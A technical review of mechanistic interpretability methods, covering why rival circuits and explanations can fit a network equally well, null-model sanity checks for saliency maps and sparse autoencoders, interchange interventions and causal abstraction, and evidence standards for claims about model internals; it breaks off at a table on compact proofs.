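*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit behind this behaviour and scores each candidate by setting the parts outside it to 0. In circuit {A}, B is 0, so the output equals A, which equals X. Circuit {B} works the same way, and {A, B} is the whole model. All three match the model on every input. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

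Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so no preference that treats them alike could break the tie.

The researcher can choose between the circuits by setting A and B by hand, one at a time, and checking what each circuit predicts. A circuit that omits a part predicts that setting that part will have no effect.

| Test | Model's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
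|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row, but the preference for small circuits had ruled it out. If a developer trusted {A} and deleted A to stop the output from following X, the output would still follow X because B would still be there.

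### Three choices that decide whether there is a tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability problem by three choices. The query distribution is the set of questions that an explanation should answer about the model, with a weight for each. The set of admissible explanations contains the candidates, such as all circuits or all linear models. The discrepancy measure gives the distance between an explanation's answer and the true one. An explanation e then has an overall error:

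error(e) = average over queries q of D( model's answer to q, e's answer to q )

The problem is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant. In the example, the admissible explanations are the four circuits, and D is how often two outputs differ. If the only queries are ordinary runs, three circuits have zero error. More ordinary runs would not separate them, because the tie is exact. Adding the other rows of the table leaves only one circuit with zero error.

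Explanations can fit equally well for two reasons. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the observations, just as many curves pass through the same few points. It mainly affects methods that predict or describe without intervening, such as input attributions and sparse autoencoders. The main remedy is to narrow the set of admissible explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. Overdetermination means that the model contains several mechanisms, such as A and B, that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and circuit searches, and the main remedy is to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

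If some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shorten the list of explanations that do so but never lengthen it. Finding the right queries is easy in a model with two parts, because it is obvious which parts to set. It is harder in a large network, which may have spare pathways that become active only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open how to find interventions that would separate these pathways.

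### Counting every explanation of a small network

For most networks, nobody can list all the candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks with only two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They called two explanations incompatible if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

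In one tiny network, researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then listed every way to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such labelings on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. A neuron passed if copying its value from a run on one input into a run on another had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to assign the steps to neurons with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

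A neuron from another of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. The neuron is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. It computes "not both" if a researcher sets the threshold for "on" between the lowest two levels, and XOR if the threshold is between the highest two. Either label can be part of a consistent account of the whole circuit, and they list 24 such accounts.

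Some of the 24 explanations barely differ. Two of them, for example, differ only in whether a neuron computes the OR of two earlier neurons or copies the first. These labels disagree only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which no input to the network produces. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations, but the choice between "not both" and XOR is a real disagreement about what the neuron does.

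As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because each neuron had more to do. A language model has far more tasks than these networks but also far more parts, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

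### Rival explanations of language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found one IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on all the test sentences. Repeating the search gave 20 good circuits, and one version had only three connections.

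The researchers conclude that several mechanisms coexist during normal operation, but one of their results fits poorly with the idea that the two circuits are independent pathways like A and B. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, along with the rest of the network. If the second circuit were an independent pathway, the model should still be able to do the task, but its accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Perhaps the 96 connections that the circuits share are crucial, or perhaps the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the second circuit would show what a stripped-down GPT-2 can do, which may differ from what the intact model does.

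In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for competing explanations within small groups of neurons. The models had to answer questions in two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it was when the model did only the first step. This often made the model answer "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

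Across three models, the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. When two answers are nearly tied, many different small groups of neurons may each be enough to change which one the model prefers.

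Sparse autoencoders also give different results when researchers repeat the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

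A feature that appears in only one run could still be real. If the model used a million features and each autoencoder could represent only 131,000, two runs could find mostly different features, all of them real. But when overlap is low, researchers can't present one run's dictionary as *the* features of the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits are similarly unstable when researchers replace examples with equivalent ones.

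### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, the salmon's brain activity appeared to predict the social emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism researchers are looking for. For AI models, the usual null model is a network with random weights.

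In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps of images. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation barely changed, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained model.

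After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of the network, the maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer was now unrelated to the original map. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed this. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

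A failure on this test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When a picture has one prominent object, a good map and an edge detector may both mark it, so the test can't easily distinguish them.

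### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

When a language model describes a sparse autoencoder's features, researchers often score each description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, though the random copies of the smallest models scored lower.

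The autoencoders' results on the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still passes on information about its input, and a feature that is active on one particular word can be described accurately even if training didn't produce it. Heap and colleagues found mostly such features in the random copies, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. The average score didn't show this difference because an accurate description of a trivial feature scores as high as an accurate description of an abstract one.

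In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activity when it is active. In the most successful baseline, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

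The "close" limit was loose, requiring a cosine similarity of only 0.8 between the final and starting directions, where 1 means identical. A direction of length 1 could then have a learned component of length up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the baseline could still learn a good deal. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% after full training, and scores for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Training therefore improves the directions, and the scores reflect some of the improvement. But an autoencoder with entirely random directions still does better than many researchers would have expected.

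Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activity, which they generated from 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild the activity fairly well from the wrong features, which is an example of underspecification where the right answer is known. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

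### What a comparison with chance can show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a statistical test. A researcher calculates a score for the explanation of the real model, then applies the same method to a number of null models, N, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that null models rarely do as well as the real one. If none of 100 null models does, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

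The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random weights. The test measures what training added, which is what matters if the claim is that the model learned to compute the property.

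Passing a test against one null model does not rule out other explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the original 12 had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activity on one question with their activity on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because they behaved nearly the same on every question. The model depended on this steady activity, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city, a distinction that the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed.

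Comparing an explanation with a null model also reveals little about whether rival explanations fit equally well. In the A-or-B model, {A} and {B} both do better than the empty circuit, so the comparison gives no reason to choose between them. Causal methods need null models too, since some can fit an algorithm to a random network.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three strict tests for circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs. In the independence test, the network's performance without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

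They tested circuits in two small networks compiled from known programs and four circuits from earlier research.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Completing repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

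The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, without much effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random ones were 90% of the size of the full model.

Passing two of the strict tests, equivalence and independence, is weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes if the data don't show a difference or a connection, and a small dataset may not show one that exists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each input, not by how much, so a circuit that was far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest would pass.

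Failing a test doesn't always mean that the circuit is bad, either. The tests are based on two ideals, that removing a circuit should destroy the ability and that a circuit should contain nothing superfluous. No circuit in the A-or-B model meets both. Removing {A} leaves the output intact, and {A, B} contains a part it doesn't need. When a model has spare pathways, researchers therefore have to decide whether they want a circuit that is enough for the behaviour or one that includes everything that could produce it.

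### Whether rivals are a problem

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and few people would conclude from this that physicists don't understand how a pendulum moves.

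Explanations can also differ in how much detail they give about the same thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit therefore always has more than one faithful interpretation, since the circuit itself is trivially one. The three-step procedure for IOI and a list of the 26 heads that carry it out can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing only explanations that simplify the network in the same way.

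The pragmatic reply works when the competing explanations lead to the same conclusions about everything the user wants to know. {A} and {B} predict the output on ordinary inputs equally well, but either would mislead a developer who wants to delete a part.

Researchers can test whether rival circuits are interchangeable by substituting one for another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with circuits for common and rare words, the circuits mostly worked in each other's place, so the differences in their connections were little cause for concern. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits found by varying seven analysis choices, each in a defensible way, were not functionally interchangeable. Which of those circuits a company put in a regulatory filing could therefore matter.

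Sometimes two useful accounts can't both be true. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Each account had seemed valid by itself. To choose between them, researchers would need an experiment for which the accounts predict different results, or another reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. In the A-or-B model, though, simplicity didn't favor either account.

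*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the rival explanations if no available experiment can distinguish them, rather than only the one the method returned. For example, someone who had tested the A-or-B model only on ordinary inputs would report that either part is sufficient on its own. A developer who read this would not expect deleting just one part to have much effect.

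## Whether the named parts cause the behaviour

An explanation that names a part of a network usually makes several claims about that part, and each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher says that one of its neurons stores a + b. This implies that the neuron's activity contains the value of a + b, that this activity affects the output, and that the rest of the network uses that activity as the value of a + b and adds c to it.

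### Information that is present but unused

Researchers usually test for presence by training a probe to read the information from the part's activity. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example of an adding network that would mislead anyone who relied on a probe alone. It has three neurons:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + b + c

h₃ = c

The network's output is h₂, and the other two neurons, h₁ and h₃, don't affect it. When the input (a, b, c) is (1, 2, 3), the three neurons are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on h₁ recovers a + b exactly on every input, but setting h₁ to 100 on this input would still leave the output at 6.

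Ablation can show whether a network uses a part, as in the circuit scores, but it removes everything the part carries. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) instead removed one property at a time from the last layer of BERT. They trained a probe to read the property, deleted the directions of activity that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer, then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

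Deleting directions can damage a model whatever information they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. The figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
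| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can tell fairly well where phrases start, but removing this information from BERT did not make its word predictions worse. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. This is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

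The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to delete 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting random ones did nearly as much damage. In another check, they gave BERT the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the step that predicts words. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also deleted other useful information.

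The result for phrases doesn't show that BERT never uses them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them. Their method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

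Even a large drop shows only that the model uses the information, not how. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds four numbers. One neuron stores the sum of the first two, another stores the sum of the last two, and the output adds them. On (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons equal 7, and integrated gradients gives each an attribution of 7. The attributions are correct, but they don't show which numbers each neuron adds.

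### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention directly tests whether a part plays the role that an explanation gives it. A researcher runs the network on one input (the source) and records the part's value. The researcher then runs the network on a different input (the base), replaces the part's value with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the network finish. If the explanation is right, it should predict the new output.

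In the adding example, let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The network normally outputs 6 on the base. If a neuron stores a + b, its value on the source is 9. If we insert 9 into the run on the base, the network should add the base's c, 3, and output 12. The network that ignores h₁ would still output 6, so this test detects the error that the probe missed.

An output of 12 would not settle the matter, though. Each number in the source is larger by 3 than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

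| What the neuron stores | Output with the value from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the value from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| Nothing that the output uses | 6 | 6 |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such tests. The researcher first writes the explanation as an algorithm with named variables. Here, S = a + b and the output is S + c. The researcher then aligns each variable with a set of neurons and makes the same swap in both systems. In the algorithm, S is given the value it has on the source input. In the network, the aligned neurons are given the values they have on that input. If the two outputs match for every swap of every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that preserves its causes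 and effects.

If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source for S alone. For larger models, researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the algorithm predicts the network's output. When the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the measure is simply how often the algorithm and the network give the same output. As with the circuit scores, the result depends on which inputs the researcher samples. It also needs to be compared with chance, which is about 50% for a yes-or-no output if both answers are equally common.

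Geiger and colleagues (2021) used the method on two networks trained to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The labels came from a known algorithm that works up from pairs of words to pairs of phrases. They found that a BERT model with 88% accuracy followed part of the algorithm's structure, but found no sign of it in a simpler network with 46% accuracy.

A perfect score can leave open whether the network has already added a and b. Suppose the aligned part is two neurons, one storing a and the other b, and the network adds them later. Swapping both neurons together gives exactly the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This supports the claim that the part plays the role of a + b in the later computation, even though the network hasn't done the addition yet. A researcher could find this out by swapping one neuron at a time. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping a alone would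 give 9. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets up this kind of comparison for GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it tests whether the model still holds the numbers separately, has added one of the three possible pairs, or has added all three.

### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

Networks often spread a value across many neurons, so researchers also swap activity along a single direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. In distributed alignment search, they train the direction until swapping along it produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

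Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant: it could affect the output but is zero on every input. If we swap the component along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the three neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap makes this direction appear to carry x only because it transfers part of the difference in h₁ between the two runs to h₂, which then changes the output through a connection that the network never otherwise uses.

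Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They swapped activity between sentences that differed only in whether Mary or John came first, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. They trained two directions for these swaps, one in the eighth layer's block of neurons, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and one in the running total that passes between layers. They also repeated each swap after removing the component of the direction that the relevant later parts of the model can't read. Each figure is the percentage by which a swap reduced the logit difference, so 100% would bring it to zero.

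| What they swapped | Block of neurons | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its readable component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three swaps worked. In the block of neurons, removing the unreadable component eliminated most of the effect, and swapping everything made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The directions also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so they were not just fitted to the training sentences. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

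Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same check to the small network's h₃, which everyone agrees carries x. When they keep only the readable component of that direction, the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so by this standard the correct direction would also be an illusion.

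Their calculation uses the component at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the readable component of h₃ gives the full 5. But the suspicious direction has the same readable component and so also gives 5, which means the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's axes would exchange the two directions' roles.

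The evidence from GPT-2 small is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues interpret the direction in the block of neurons as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several parts often contribute to one signal, and that three parts with effects this large would together change the answer. The −8% effect of swapping all of the block's activity is harder to dismiss. If the block normally passed information about which name came first to later layers, that swap should have had at least some of the effect of swapping one direction.

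The block may still contain two real pathways that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, since they expect to find such directions in nearly every block between two communicating parts. Wu and colleagues prefer to call these directions discoveries about the network's structure. That is reasonable if the aim is to find ways to change the model's behaviour, but a direction that only works during a swap doesn't explain what the model does without the swap. Swapping the whole part as well is an easy way to check for this problem.

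### Mappings that do the network's work

A direction is a linear way to read a network. Researchers can also use a nonlinear mapping, often another neural network, which translates the activity into new variables, lets them swap one of these, and translates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these assumptions:

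- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, like those in the adding example. Roughly, it holds because a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activity. It can then calculate any variable the algorithm uses and, after a swap, produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Such a mapping could find a + b in an adding network that never calculates it, because the mapping would do the addition itself.

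The proof shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that training can find one or that the mapping will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and tested them on separate IOI sentences. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. With a nonlinear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models of every size with random weights, even though those models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

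Linear mappings gave a more sensible result. In the largest model, their score was close to perfect only towards the end of training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. In practice, nonlinear mappings did not fit every algorithm. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, an algorithm that began by copying the first object scored near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear mapping was too small for this algorithm.

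Allowing only linear mappings would avoid the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and some networks seem to store some variables in other ways. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave open in their theory whether storage is linear, so that researchers can test it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. Researchers can at least check whether the same mapping scores lower on a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. A linear mapping also needs the check for dormant pathways, since the misleading directions in GPT-2 small were linear.

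### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

One reason to find the part responsible for a behaviour is to change that behaviour. ROME, an editing method from 2022, replaces a fact by altering the weights of one block of neurons, so that a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Its developers chose which block to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the name of the subject until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity in one place and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

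*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, gave correctly, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing were a good guide, edits should have worked better where restoring the activity had helped more. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

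ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success that tracing could have explained. But Hase and colleagues report similar results for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also tried four other kinds of edit. Tracing predicted success best for one they had designed to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

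Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation. They showed that a ROME edit has roughly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the block. When they removed the component of that direction that later parts can't read, the intervention almost stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a block that doesn't store the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse question of whether a successful edit shows where the model stored something. On Makelov and colleagues' account, a successful edit at one location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there unless edits elsewhere fail.

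### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many disputes in interpretability come from claims that go beyond the evidence. It sorts claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, a standard classification in the study of causation. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

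| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing it affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new ways of tricking the model |
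| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A claim that information is present belongs to the first level, and a claim that the model uses a part on average belongs to the second. A claim about a part's role doesn't fit any single level. For example, researchers can often make a model refuse more by adding a certain direction to its activity. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the direction can control refusal, but not that it is the model's own variable for refusal, because it might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. To support the stronger claim, they want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input and affects little else. Ideally, researchers would also show that an algorithm containing the variable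 is a causal abstraction of the model.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to circuits. If swapping a part's activity changes the behaviour on average, the part is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but the model may not need it. They treat the claim that the model needs a part as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input without that part.

They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest ones. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one value changed, as in the swap on (1, 2, 3), whereas nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that researchers can measure and alter every value in a network exactly. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed during the rerun,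 which Joshi and colleagues also stress, and whether the altered activity represents refusal or something that usually accompanies it.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often they exceeded the evidence. They compared the level of evidence each method provides with the level implied by the claim's wording, such as "encodes" or "mediates". About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers call these potential gaps because such verbs may be conventional in the field. The count depends heavily on how they classified the verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, but many readers would take it to mean only that a probe can find the information.

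## Whether the explanation is simpler than the model

A network passes every causal test when it serves as its own explanation. If the explanation has a variable for every neuron, swapping a neuron's value between runs always has exactly the predicted effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that an abstraction this complex would have no clear purpose. They think a good explanation uses regularities in what the model does to describe it more briefly.

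They distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions. Conciseness counts the bits needed to write it down, given what the reader already knows. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can disagree. Suppose two sparse autoencoders describe the same activity equally well, one with 20 active features out of 131,072 and the other with 25 out of 1,024. The first is more parsimonious. But picking out a feature takes 17 bits in the first dictionary (2¹⁷ = 131,072) and only 10 in the second. If each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the totals are

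first: 20 × (17 + 8) = 500 bits

second: 25 × (10 + 8) = 450 bits

and the second is more concise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that description length gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

Measuring complexity by length has a different problem, because a short program can take very long to run. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the whole network, but reading them doesn't show how the network chooses a move. A useful measure therefore has to count the work of using an explanation as well as its length.

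### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured that work by converting an explanation into a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The bound's tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

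"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, the kind of network used for language models, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. This brute-force check proves a model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model.

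The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this type is right on the input 12, 40, 7, 23 if it is right on all the related inputs that keep 40 as the largest number and 23 as the last, and use at most one of 12 and 7. They therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers. They call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Shorter proofs rely on further approximations.

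| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
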